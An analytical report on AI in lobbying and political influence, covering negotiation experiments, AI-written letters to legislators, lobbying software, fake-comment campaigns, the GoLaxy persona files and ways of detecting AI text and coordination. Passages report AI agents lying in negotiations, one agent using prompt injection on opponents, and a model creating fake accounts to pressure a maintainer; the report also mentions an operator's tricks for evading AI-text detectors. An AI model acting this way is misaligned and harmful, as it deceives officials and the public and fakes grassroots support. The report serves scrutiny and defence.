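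GPT-5's lead on price was statistically significant, but the students' lead on the job offer was not. GPT-5 was always the buyer in the price case, and no pairs of students played it for comparison, so some of the gap could come from the buyer's position. Zhu and colleagues assigned roles at random for the job offer, but the students had received extra coaching just beforehand.

In negotiations between AI models, those that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share, about two percentage points more for a typical difference in lying. Grok 4's rate of lying was about 11% and Gemini 3 Pro's was about 40%, as judged by other language models. Models often lied more in price bargaining, where a seller's claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

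### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a field experiment on state legislators. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on each of six issues, including guns, taxes and abortion. The researchers gave 12 of these letters to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as examples for writing more. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3.

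Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that reply rates to letters written by GPT-3 and by students differed by only 2% overall, and did not differ on three of the six issues. With about 16,000 letters in each group, the experiment was large enough to detect a small gap, so the similarity is convincing. GPT-3 was also far weaker than current models, whose letters would presumably be harder to tell from a student's.

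The experiment shows that legislators' offices treated the two kinds of letter almost alike, but not that either kind changed anyone's mind. A staff member can send a polite reply without the legislator ever seeing the letter, and a reply doesn't commit the legislator to a vote. To measure influence, the researchers would also have needed to include legislators who received no letters and compare the groups' later votes or public statements.

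The experiment is more informative about the effort needed to write letters. Offices that count letters to gauge local opinion depend on each one taking some effort. If one person can produce thousands that staff can't distinguish from students' work, the count no longer measures how many voters care. A campaign that sent such letters under the names of invented voters would be manipulating the office, even if every argument in them were sound.

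### Personal targeting and plain information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is a much larger study, based on 91,000 conversations in which AI models tried to change people's political opinions. It compares three ways of tailoring the argument to the person:

- The model saw the person's starting opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their own explanation of it.
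- The researchers trained the model on other people's opinions and explanations, together with nine facts about each person, such as age, ideology and party.
- A second model used all this information to select the reply most likely to persuade the person.

Tailoring helped, but much less than using a larger model or training it further to be persuasive. The researchers also used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it include more of these claims. This suggests that people respond to the amount of information, though the count doesn't show how much of it was true.

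If the same applied to officials, an adviser would gain more from a briefing full of facts than from a psychological profile. Politicians already name timely and useful information as the main benefit of lobbying, which gives some reason to expect this. But committee members may already have been briefed by both sides, and their staff can check a claim before the vote, whereas a member of the public may be hearing the facts for the first time.

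A legislator can also find an argument convincing but still vote with their party, whereas a study participant gives up nothing by moving ten points along a scale. In Li and colleagues' simulated Congress, members relied far more on the leaders' votes than on district information. Persuading one leader might therefore achieve more than persuading several ordinary members, a possibility that a study of isolated individuals can't test.

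The weak effect of personal targeting may not carry over to officials either. The tailored models had data on people's demographics and opinions, while a stakeholder map can include which factory closure would hurt a member's district or which amendment the member has sought for years. An adviser can also offer to change the proposal itself. It is reasonable to expect larger gains from this kind of tailoring, but that is a guess until somebody tests it on officials.

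The average effect of a message is also a poor guide to whether it will change a particular vote. Suppose a committee of 11 opposes a bill by seven to four. The bill passes only if at least two opponents switch sides, so a message that moves every member slightly towards it may not change the result, while one that usually fails could reverse it by persuading those two.

### AI on boards and committees

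Researchers at the business schools Wharton and INSEAD compared human boards with a simulated board of AI agents. INSEAD's *Can AI boards outperform human ones* reports that evaluators scored the boards on eight criteria and that the AI board did significantly better on several, including decision quality and use of evidence. The human boards lost focus, repeated the same discussions and overlooked data.

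Stern says in *Aye robot* that there were six human boards and only one AI board. All seven had the same agenda, and the human directors met for two hours. If the boards had been equally good, the AI board would still have had a one-in-seven chance of coming first. The case was an exercise, so no later profit or loss could show which board had decided well. Language models are good at producing orderly discussions that cite the documents, and evaluators may reward that even when the decision is no better.

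In a separate exercise, an AI system advised a board but had no vote. *The AI director that never cast a vote*, published by New Zealand's Institute of Directors, describes how the AI and the directors disagreed over a €600 million reserve. The AI treated the reserve as money to put to better use, but the directors kept it because it gave the family behind the company the power to refuse a takeover or outside investors. The exercise is a useful example of a board rejecting AI advice, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the advice improved any decision.

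Neither exercise tested whether a biased assistant can shift a group's choice. That would require giving many committees the same case, half with an assistant that secretly favours one option and half with a neutral assistant. Researchers could adapt the method of *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026), in which groups of three people bargained live using three kinds of AI help in random order: an adviser, a coach and a delegate that could act for them.

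An assistant that the whole board uses could sway its decisions more than a biased memo to one director. If the assistant gives all the directors the same slanted summary, each will hear the others repeat it and may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. But directors who compare notes could also notice what the summary leaves out. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone on the board has read the original documents.

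AI agents may be a cheap substitute for some of the volunteers in such tests. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) measured how well people led groups of AI agents in solving problems, then randomly assigned the same leaders to several human teams. Leaders who did well with AI agents also tended to improve the human teams' results. Good leaders asked more questions and shared the conversation more evenly. This supports using AI agents to measure how well a person leads a group, but it is much weaker support for using them to predict how a particular board will vote, since the teams were solving problems together and had no opposing interests.

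### Repeated dealings, real stakes and rivals

The relationships in these experiments are much shorter than those between a lobbyist and a committee chair, who may deal with each other for decades. The longest lasted 20 games, played by Sarker and colleagues' agents, which carried over only their trust scores and had no memory of what anyone had said. Vaccaro and colleagues studied single encounters, so the agent that used prompt injection never faced its dissatisfied opponents again. Someone who tricked a minister's office in a similar way would probably not get a second meeting.

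The stakes were also low. The students in Zhu and colleagues' study negotiated for course credit, feedback and a lottery entry, and AI players lose nothing when their points go down. A minister who gives way may lose an election, and a director who backs the wrong merger may be fired. Such risks could make real decision-makers more stubborn than the volunteers, or more willing to accept a safe compromise.

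Opponents in a real dispute also try to win over the same people. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a negotiating program, trained one-to-one, that began failing to find partners when other agents competed with it for the same limited demand. A version trained against rivals avoided this problem but failed because the data it received in the tournament didn't match its training data. The letters to state legislators also had no organised reply from the other side, so even a measured effect on votes might have shrunk once opponents started writing.

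Most of these experiments don't test the choice of whom to approach, because the researchers decide who meets whom. Small groups also limit that choice. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) cites the objection that games with two or three agents can't show how coalitions form. In a group of three, two members can ally against the third, as in Ali's games, but an adviser can approach the members in only six different orders, compared with 5,040 in a group of seven.

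For *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) interviewed professional negotiators, who said that agreements often grow out of a series of smaller deals. They then built games around the choice of whom to approach first. Players choose a partner and make commitments they can't take back before moving to the next partner. The researchers tested planning and learning programs, none of them language models. Some pursued quick gains, some avoided risky commitments, and others accepted early losses to secure progress. No program did best in every kind of game, even though every player had complete information about the others' preferences. The best order of approach seems to depend on the structure of the dispute, so an adviser's success in one negotiation may be a poor guide to whom to approach first in the next.

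## AI tools now used to map and influence decision-makers

Companies already sell AI tools that identify relevant officials, trace their connections and draft messages to them. Nearly all public claims about how well these tools work come from the sellers. Allegations of misuse come from journalists, leaked files and campaigners on the losing side, and the accused companies usually deny them. Public records or people without a stake in the matter confirm a smaller set of facts.

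### Products that tell lobbyists whom to approach

Bloomberg Government's product guide *AI for Government Relations* describes software that answers plain-English questions about members of Congress, their staff and their views on an issue. The software identifies the people who matter to a client's issue, shows what the company calls networks of influence, and writes a summary a lobbyist can take into a meeting. The company says the software draws on checked legislative records and staff directories instead of the open web.

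GovBuddy's *Meet Politics.AI, Transforming Legislative Decision-Making with Advanced AI Insights* describes a competing program for state legislatures that predicts representatives' votes from their past votes, party and public statements. For a new bill, the program also identifies legislators who have consistently supported or opposed similar bills, and the four most relevant committees.

Fed10, a five-person San Francisco company, wants to replace consultants as well as the research. Three people who had lobbied Nevada's legislature as teenagers founded it in 2025. YesPress' *Fed10 Turned Lobbying Into Software* (2026), a promotional profile, describes AI agents that read every bill in Congress and the 50 state legislatures. For each client, the agents classify a bill as a threat or an opportunity, draft an amendment, and work out whom to call and what to say.

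All the entries in this table are sellers' claims:

| What a stakeholder map needs | What the products offer |
|---|---|
| Position | Records on similar bills (GovBuddy); alignment on issues (Bloomberg Government) |
| Clout | Relevant committees (GovBuddy); networks of influence (Bloomberg Government) |
| Salience | No separate score |
| A way to approach each person | Meeting summaries (Bloomberg Government); whom to call and what to say (Fed10) |

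The lack of a salience score is a serious problem, because a lobbyist using a tool that lists everyone on the right committee could focus on a member who will hardly take part. The sellers also don't say that their products simulate how the actors would bargain or which coalition they would form, so the products seem closer to very fast research tools than to Bueno de Mesquita's software.

The most believable benefit of these tools is probably speed. Fed10's founders say they started the company after their paid consultants missed a last-minute committee change, which killed one of their bills. According to the profile, US legislatures consider well over 100,000 bills in a busy year, and a committee can amend a bill and vote it through within 48 hours. Software that reads every amendment as it appears could give a client an extra day to respond, even if it doesn't model who influences whom.

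The evidence that Fed10 changes decisions is much weaker. The company says it spotted a bill that would have cost a client $10 million a year, but that doesn't show that Fed10 helped stop it. The founders' main legislative success, a Nevada law that they say affects about 344,000 people a year, dates from their time in high school, before the company existed.

### What 95% accuracy would have to beat

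GovBuddy's *Control the Legislative Process Before It Controls You* promises customers that they can "predict legislative votes with 95% accuracy". The company gives the same figure for predicting whether a bill will pass with another of its products, which tracks bills in New York, California and Ohio. It describes no test behind either number. In June 2026, GovBuddy's *AI built for the ones who move policy* still promised vote forecasts but gave no percentage.

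The obvious baseline for predicting votes is to assume that every member follows the party. CalMatters (2026) compared the votes California's current legislators have cast since 2023 with the majority position in each member's party. The table shows how often this assumption would have been right, including for the three members who broke with their party most often, all Republicans.

| Legislator | Party-line rule correct |
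|---|---|
| Average for all members | More than 99% |
| Carl DeMaio | 94.5% |
| Juan Alanis | 93% |
| Greg Wallis | 92% |

Over 1,000 typical votes, the party-line rule would make fewer than ten mistakes, and a program with 95% accuracy would make 50. The program could still be worth buying if it predicted when Wallis would vote against his party. He represents a competitive district that he first won by 85 votes, and in 2026 he was the only Republican to support several Democratic bills, including one to protect abortion providers from arrest. Accuracy averaged over all members doesn't measure how well the program predicts such votes.

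The party-line rule has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the party's majority position, which nobody knows for certain until the vote. This hardly matters for Democrats, who vote "no" less than 1% of the time. Republicans vote "no" around 20% of the time, so someone using the rule would have to find out where the party stood on each bill before the vote.

Abstentions are a bigger complication. CalMatters did not count a member as breaking ranks for abstaining when the party voted "yes", yet California legislators often abstain to avoid offending a powerful group or a colleague. A bill needs "yes" votes from a majority of all members, or 41 of the 80 in the Assembly, so an abstention hurts it as much as a "no". In 2026, only one Democrat voted against a bill that would let Californians sue companies for forming harmful monopolies, but several others who had expressed concerns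 did not vote. A program that could predict those abstentions would give a lobbyist information that the party-line rule doesn't. GovBuddy doesn't say whether its 95% includes them.

The baseline for the claim about bills depends on when the company makes its prediction. California lawmakers introduce nearly 5,000 bills in a two-year session, and nearly all those that reach a public hearing or a floor vote pass, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. Predicting that every bill at that stage will pass would probably be at least 95% accurate.

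Predicting a bill's fate on the day of its introduction is much harder. The legislature sent 2,252 bills to the governor, a little under half of those introduced in a session, so always predicting the same outcome would be right only about half the time. Getting 95% right at that point would be impressive. It would also be useful because, as GovBuddy correctly says, most failed bills die in committee and not in a vote. A buyer would need to see dated predictions for a full session, with separate results for each stage.

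### What lobbyists say they use AI for

*AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026) describes more modest uses among Canadian lobbyists, who value the time AI saves them but don't think it can replace strategy or relationships. It also cites Canada's lobbying commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, who said lobbyists who use AI must still take reasonable steps not to mislead officials with the data they share.

Bloomberg Government's undated article *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises* gives a similar account of American lobbying. Cristina Antelo, who runs the lobbying firm Ferox Strategies, said some of her junior staff used AI to monitor and transcribe congressional hearings. Another lobbyist thought AI could help small firms like his analyse legislation quickly enough to compete with larger ones. He and others said they would resist using AI to write proposed legislation, a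 service Fed10 now advertises.

Rich Gold, who leads the public policy group at the law firm Holland & Knight, told Law360 that tools that contact lawmakers directly would be more controversial than ones that monitor hearings. He expected products to cover every part of the business within three to five years. But he didn't think they would remove the need to walk into a congressional office, read the member for 30 seconds and work out how to influence them.

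These accounts support Struić's expectation that AI will make parts of lobbying cheaper, especially for small firms. They are weaker evidence about what AI can't do. Lobbyists sell their relationships, so they have a commercial reason to say that software can't replace them. Bloomberg Government advises customers to leave strategy and relationships to people, which is sensible but also what those customers would like to hear. Lobbyists would also be unlikely to tell a reporter if they used AI to look for a legislator's weak points.

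### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

Carrying out a plan used to require many people with good contacts. A campaign in Southern California shows that a software company can do some of that work with mass email, but it is unclear whether AI wrote any of the messages.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers targets for selling electric models and made them pay a fee on each gas model. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with fewer than ten comments on an ordinary agenda item. The board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee.

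Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which republishes a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

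Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, and Klink described their method in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Board members hold their seats through other offices, such as county supervisor, so CiviClick looked for voters in the areas they represented. It contacted more than half a million people, talked about household bills instead of pollutants, and encouraged personal messages rather than form letters. When the district amended the rules halfway through, the company ran a second round, which Klink says produced three times as many emails as the first.

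In the terms of a stakeholder model, the campaign tried to raise the salience of a technical rule for board members by making it look like something their voters would remember. That is ordinary lobbying if the voters really wrote, or knowingly signed, the emails. The main facts have very different standing:

| Statement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CiviClick generated more than 20,000 emails | Documented | Public records, which district staff confirmed |
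| Some people never sent the emails that carried their names | Documented for three people | Their replies to the district |
| AI wrote or personalised the emails | Alleged | CiviClick sells this service, but Clevinger denies using it here |
| The emails decided the vote | Claimed by the consultant | Klink says the platform made the "ultimate difference" |

The evidence about false names is alarming but very limited. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff wrote to 172 of the apparent senders and received five replies. Two confirmed that they had written, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of emails sent without permission could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was not random, because each person decided whether to answer. Someone asked about an email they never sent might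 be especially likely to reply out of puzzlement, or might delete the question as spam.

Staff also noticed that several messages came from one CiviClick address but carried different people's names, though a platform that sends mail for its users might do that legitimately. Another email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. This suggests carelessness, but either a person or software could have made the mistake. The district examined the emails' language and metadata and did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

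It is even harder to tell whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The board rejected the rules seven to five, so two opponents would have had to switch sides for the rules to win a majority. Clevinger said his side won by one vote, but one switch would only have produced a tie. None of these accounts identifies a member who voted "no" because of the emails.

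The board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023, and a US attorney had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes.

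Both sides benefit from the claim that the emails were decisive. It advertises Klink and CiviClick's services, and it gives supporters of the rules a reason to reopen the decision. The Sierra Club, which had supported the rules, publicised state lawmakers' request for an investigation in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). ("Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.) The claim may still be true, but a neutral estimate of the emails' effect would have to come from someone else.

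Similar complaints have come from other places. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the apparent senders hadn't written them. Takemura notes that CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air-quality rules that carried their names. That campaign had used Speak4, a company that also advertises AI. A newspaper commentary accused the group behind the campaign of using AI, which the group denied, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*.

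An email sent in a person's name without permission deceives the official who reads it, whether a person, a template or a language model wrote the text. AI adds to the problem by varying the wording of thousands of messages, so staff can no longer recognise a campaign by its repeated text. A California bill introduced in February 2026 to let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments became law that September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

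### Files on members of Congress

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a security adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 leaked pages in Chinese that appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Mandarin and was sceptical at first. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Benson says that the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, that it has nearly 1,000 employees, and that, according to the documents, it has ties to military and civilian intelligence.

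According to the documents, the company collects millions of pieces of information from social media, uses them to build psychological profiles, and then uses a language model to run personas. These are invented online identities that look like real people and adapt what they write to the person they are talking to. Using a persona to influence an official or a voter would be manipulation even if everything it wrote about the issue were true, because the persona hides who is behind the message.

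The files include profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, all of them Republicans according to The Record, and about 2,000 other American public figures. If that is accurate, GoLaxy had profiled more than a fifth of Congress. A profile doesn't show that anyone tried to influence its subject, since embassies and lobbying firms keep files on legislators too. A coalition model would need scores for how much each legislator cares about an issue and predictions of who would side with whom, and the published descriptions mention neither.

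GoLaxy denied the claims. Axios could not independently verify the documents, which were not yet public when it reported on them in August 2025 (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*). Vanderbilt has since released them in *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive by Goldstein and Benson, so other researchers can examine them. Publication doesn't prove that the documents are genuine or that the company could do everything they describe. Some are slide presentations, in which companies often exaggerate.

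Goldstein says that sections of GoLaxy's website, including one on its government relationships, began to disappear after The New York Times asked the company for comment. GoLaxy may have removed them because it had something to hide, or because it feared bad publicity or sanctions.

The alleged campaigns took place in Asia. According to Axios, GoLaxy allegedly used personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and to counter opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. The documents mention a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but DeepSeek released its first one after both events, so any personas in those campaigns must have relied on older and probably weaker software. The Record says only that personas were "possibly" at work in the United States, and neither outlet describes a campaign against an American target.

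It is also uncertain how much the profiles would help. Personal tailoring had a fairly weak effect in the study of 91,000 political conversations described earlier, but each participant had a short conversation with a system they had agreed to talk to. A persona could spend months gaining someone's trust before raising a political subject, which the study didn't test.

An AI agent can also fake public support without being asked. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project.

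### Coalition forecasts and shareholder votes

None of these cases shows an AI model of a coalition changing a decision. The campaign against the air-quality rules got the result its client wanted, but its known method was mass email aimed at board members' constituents. GoLaxy's files describe maps of individuals, but no decision is known to have changed because of them. Sellers of the lobbying products claim to help customers choose whom to approach, but offer no comparison with what customers would have achieved without the products. Such models may still have changed decisions, since successful users may keep quiet, as with the older software.

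Shareholder votes would suit such a model well. Large investment managers in the United States must publish their main shareholdings every quarter, and funds must report every year how they voted. An investor who wanted to replace a company's directors could estimate each fund's influence from the number of shares it holds and its position from its past votes, without interviewing anyone. A language model could read each fund's voting policy and draft a letter that appeals to it.

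Salience would again be the hardest score to get. A fund that owns shares in 3,000 companies can't study every election closely, and may follow a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how investors should vote. Suppose three funds each hold 6% of the shares and follow the same adviser. Persuading the adviser would move 18% of the votes, while persuading one fund would move 6%. A map that listed only shareholders would miss the adviser, the most valuable firm to approach. This example illustrates what public filings make possible and isn't a documented campaign. The directors under attack could build the same map from the same filings.

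## Methods for detecting coordinated or hidden steering

An investor who mapped a company's shareholders from public filings would leave no sign of it, because thousands of people read the same filings. The shareholders would notice something only when the letters arrived. Most steering efforts become visible in roughly this order:

| Stage | Traces | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Interviews, purchases of voter lists, downloads of voting records | Interviewees and data sellers |
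| Modelling | Files on the adviser's computer, or prompts to an AI company's model | The adviser, the client and perhaps the AI company |
| Choosing targets | A ranked list of people and messages | The same three |
| Making contact | Emails, meetings, phone records, payments | Recipients, their staff, banks and social media platforms |
| The decision | Drafts, amendments and votes | Members, and often the public |

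Modelling stakeholders leaves no public trace. Researchers know about GoLaxy's alleged profiles of members of Congress only because somebody leaked the files. Without a leak, outsiders have to infer the modelling from the traces left by contact and money.

### Checking whether the senders exist and agreed

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments submitted were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press). An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal,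 and another 1.6 million on that side came from unidentified sources. The fake comments were split almost evenly between the two sides, so a simple count would have shown very little about public opinion.

BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes a contractor, a small advertising company, which said its online adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments submitted in their names. In fact, the company had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC proceeding. An investigator can look for this kind of copying by matching commenters against known stolen records. Some genuine commenters will appear in any large data breach, but it would be very odd for nearly all of them to appear in the same one.

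Finding out who paid was much harder. The advertising company worked for another firm, which worked for a political consultancy, which worked for Broadband for America. The New York Office of the Attorney General's *Fake Comments* traced this chain using tens of thousands of internal emails, planning documents, bank records and invoices, and hundreds of millions of data records. A legislator's staff usually can't demand such records. Even with these records, the investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. They published their findings in May 2021, more than three years after the FCC repealed the rules.

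The industry campaign also used the same methods to send half a million fake letters to Congress. According to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*, the contractors' other campaigns produced 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials.

Staff without an attorney general's powers can still write to the people named on comments and ask whether they submitted them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, did this for rules that ten federal agencies proposed between 2013 and 2017, FedScoop reported. Depending on the agency, 48% to 87% of people confirmed that they had made the comment, 5% to 30% said they had not, and the rest presumably weren't sure, according to MeriTalk.

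These figures help to interpret the three denials in five replies about the gas-heater emails in Southern California. If 30% of all senders would have denied sending the emails, as at the worst federal agency, five replies would include at least three denials by chance about one time in six. If only 5% would have denied it, the chance falls to about one in 860. To estimate the share of denials to within ten percentage points, the district would have needed about 100 replies, which at its response rate meant writing to more than 3,000 people. Telephoning a smaller random sample might have worked better.

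Agencies could make these checks easier. At eight of the ten agencies, most comments had no email address. An official explains in GAO's *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021) that agencies don't check commenters' identities and don't have to. Federal Times (2019) reported that comment websites recorded each visitor's country, browser and time of visit, but didn't link these to individual comments. Staff therefore couldn't use this data to tell whether one person had submitted hundreds of comments.

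### Detecting AI-written text

Commercial AI-text detectors are usually classifiers, programs that learn from examples of human and machine writing. An office can now also ask a leading language model who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. On a sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 2025, was 75% accurate at judging who had written the prose. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, was 94% accurate.

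Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI in a larger collection of about 36,000 documents. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. One of the study's authors works for Pangram's maker, but the results are at least as favorable to Pangram's new competitors.

Error rates differ enormously between kinds of text. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026) tested free, widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged most of the passages that people had written. The other rows in this table come from Desai and colleagues:

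| Kind of text | Share flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Written entirely by AI | 97% |
| Human ideas that AI wrote up or edited | 77–81% |
| Human, English, from existing collections | 0.01% |
| Apparently human, recent English news | 0.5–5% |
| Human, Kazakh, one free detector | 81.4% |

The news figures may overstate the errors, because Desai and colleagues relied on Pangram to decide which articles were human. But they are a reason not to expect one false alarm in 10,000 for every kind of writing. *Who Wrote This* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell cautions that this may not hold for current systems. An office with many immigrant constituents should still test its detector on letters it knows to be genuine.

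The accuracy figures published by companies that sell AI detectors mostly describe the easiest case, text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists Pangram's 2025 claim of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text and GPTZero's claim of 99.76%, with 0.08% false positives. Many constituents write a letter themselves and ask AI to tidy it, so the results for mixed texts matter more. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" labels as AI use and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positives about tenfold.

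Letters may also be too short for detectors to judge reliably. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words, far more than many emails to a legislator. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that detectors have limited reliability on short social media posts in several languages. Writers can try to hide signs of AI-generated text, too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one operator who asked for text without em dashes and in the style of a human journalist.

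Running letters through a leading model also creates a privacy risk. From the text alone, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews. The same ability could help an office identify the ghostwriter of a suspicious memo, but it could also expose a whistleblower. Identification works mainly on people who have published a lot, so it would miss most ordinary constituents and probably many lobbyists.

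### Ten thousand letters

Suppose an office receives 10,000 letters about a bill, and 2% of them come from a hidden campaign. The office's detector catches 90% of the campaign's letters and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden campaign | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Real constituents | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All letters | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged letters come from the campaign. If the office deleted them all, it would remove 180 fakes but also ignore 490 real constituents, and 20 fakes would remain. The flags are still useful for deciding whom to telephone. Staff would find a campaign letter in more than one in four calls to flagged senders, compared with one in 50 calls to senders chosen at random.

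The false-positive rate matters most here. At 0.5%, the detector would wrongly flag 49 constituents, and 79% of the flagged letters would come from the campaign. Requiring a second detector to agree can have a similar effect if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. It found 5,278 pages that both detectors flagged, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. With two such detectors, the office would wrongly flag about 25 constituents instead of 490, and would still catch at least 162 of the 200 campaign letters if the detectors' misses were unrelated or tended to coincide.

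All these figures assume that the detector recognises letters from a campaign, but an AI-text detector only recognises AI writing. Suppose 30% of the real constituents used AI to write their letters, and the campaign used it for all of its own. A perfect AI-text detector would flag 3,140 letters, of which only 200, or about 6%, came from the campaign. If the campaign paid people to write its letters instead, the detector would catch none of them.

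The office can also estimate how much of its mail comes from the campaign without accusing anyone. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of letters flagged, then divides by the difference between the detector's two rates:

(6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

This estimate depends on knowing the error rates precisely. If the office believed its false-positive rate was 4%, its estimate would be 3.1%. An office would need the estimate less if it looked for new arguments and local facts in its mail and gave less weight to the total.

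### Timing, wording and shared accounts

Other methods compare letters or accounts with one another, so they can work regardless of who wrote the text. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes how researchers link accounts that do the same things and give each link a strength. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of items both accounts posted by the number of different items posted by either. If each account posted ten web links and eight were the same, they posted 12 different links between them, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. A program then searches for groups of accounts with unusually strong links.

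Timing can reveal coordination. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that published almost identical articles on Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Investigators traced the sites to a French advertising agency. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) connects two groups of accounts partly because they quoted the same post within a few hours. All the accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

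Similar wording has become a weaker sign of coordination. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared online political activity from 2016 and 2024. In 2016, posts that made the same point used nearly identical words, mostly because people were reposting them. In 2024, such posts varied in wording. A campaign could produce this variation with a language model, though the comparison can't prove that one wrote the posts. Software can compare meanings instead of words, but this also groups together genuine constituents who share a concern, such as heating costs. Strangers may also write similar sentences because they use the same AI assistant.

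*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that coordination isn't always manipulation. A union that gives its members a template and asks them to write on Monday will produce a burst of similar letters from real people. Staff can't distinguish this from a campaign with a hidden sponsor by timing and wording alone, so they still have to check who the senders are and who organised them.

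Published tests probably overstate how well detection tools work. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard bot-detection benchmarks inflate performance by sampling users at random. A harder test would compare bots with real users who post just as often. For a legislator's office, a similar test would mix hidden campaigns with genuine ones by unions and churches. Campaigns can also adapt. One operation in OpenAI's June report planned to keep its accounts' activity separate so that platforms wouldn't notice the coordination.

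### What AI companies can see

An adviser who plans with an AI company's model may reveal the plan to that company before contacting anyone. Anthropic (2025) describes finding misuse with classifiers that check requests and answers for harm, and with software that looks for patterns across many conversations. In its 2026 report, Anthropic says it may see an operation being built but can no longer see it once the operation goes live.

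One case in Anthropic's report looks a lot like stakeholder mapping. A user whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) built files on 18 members of the European Parliament. The user also ran about 300 fake social media accounts, copied the identity of a real human rights organisation, and wrote testimony that didn't mention the UAE for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The report's overview says someone delivered ghostwritten testimony there, but the case study says Anthropic can't confirm that the testimony or the files reached their intended audiences.

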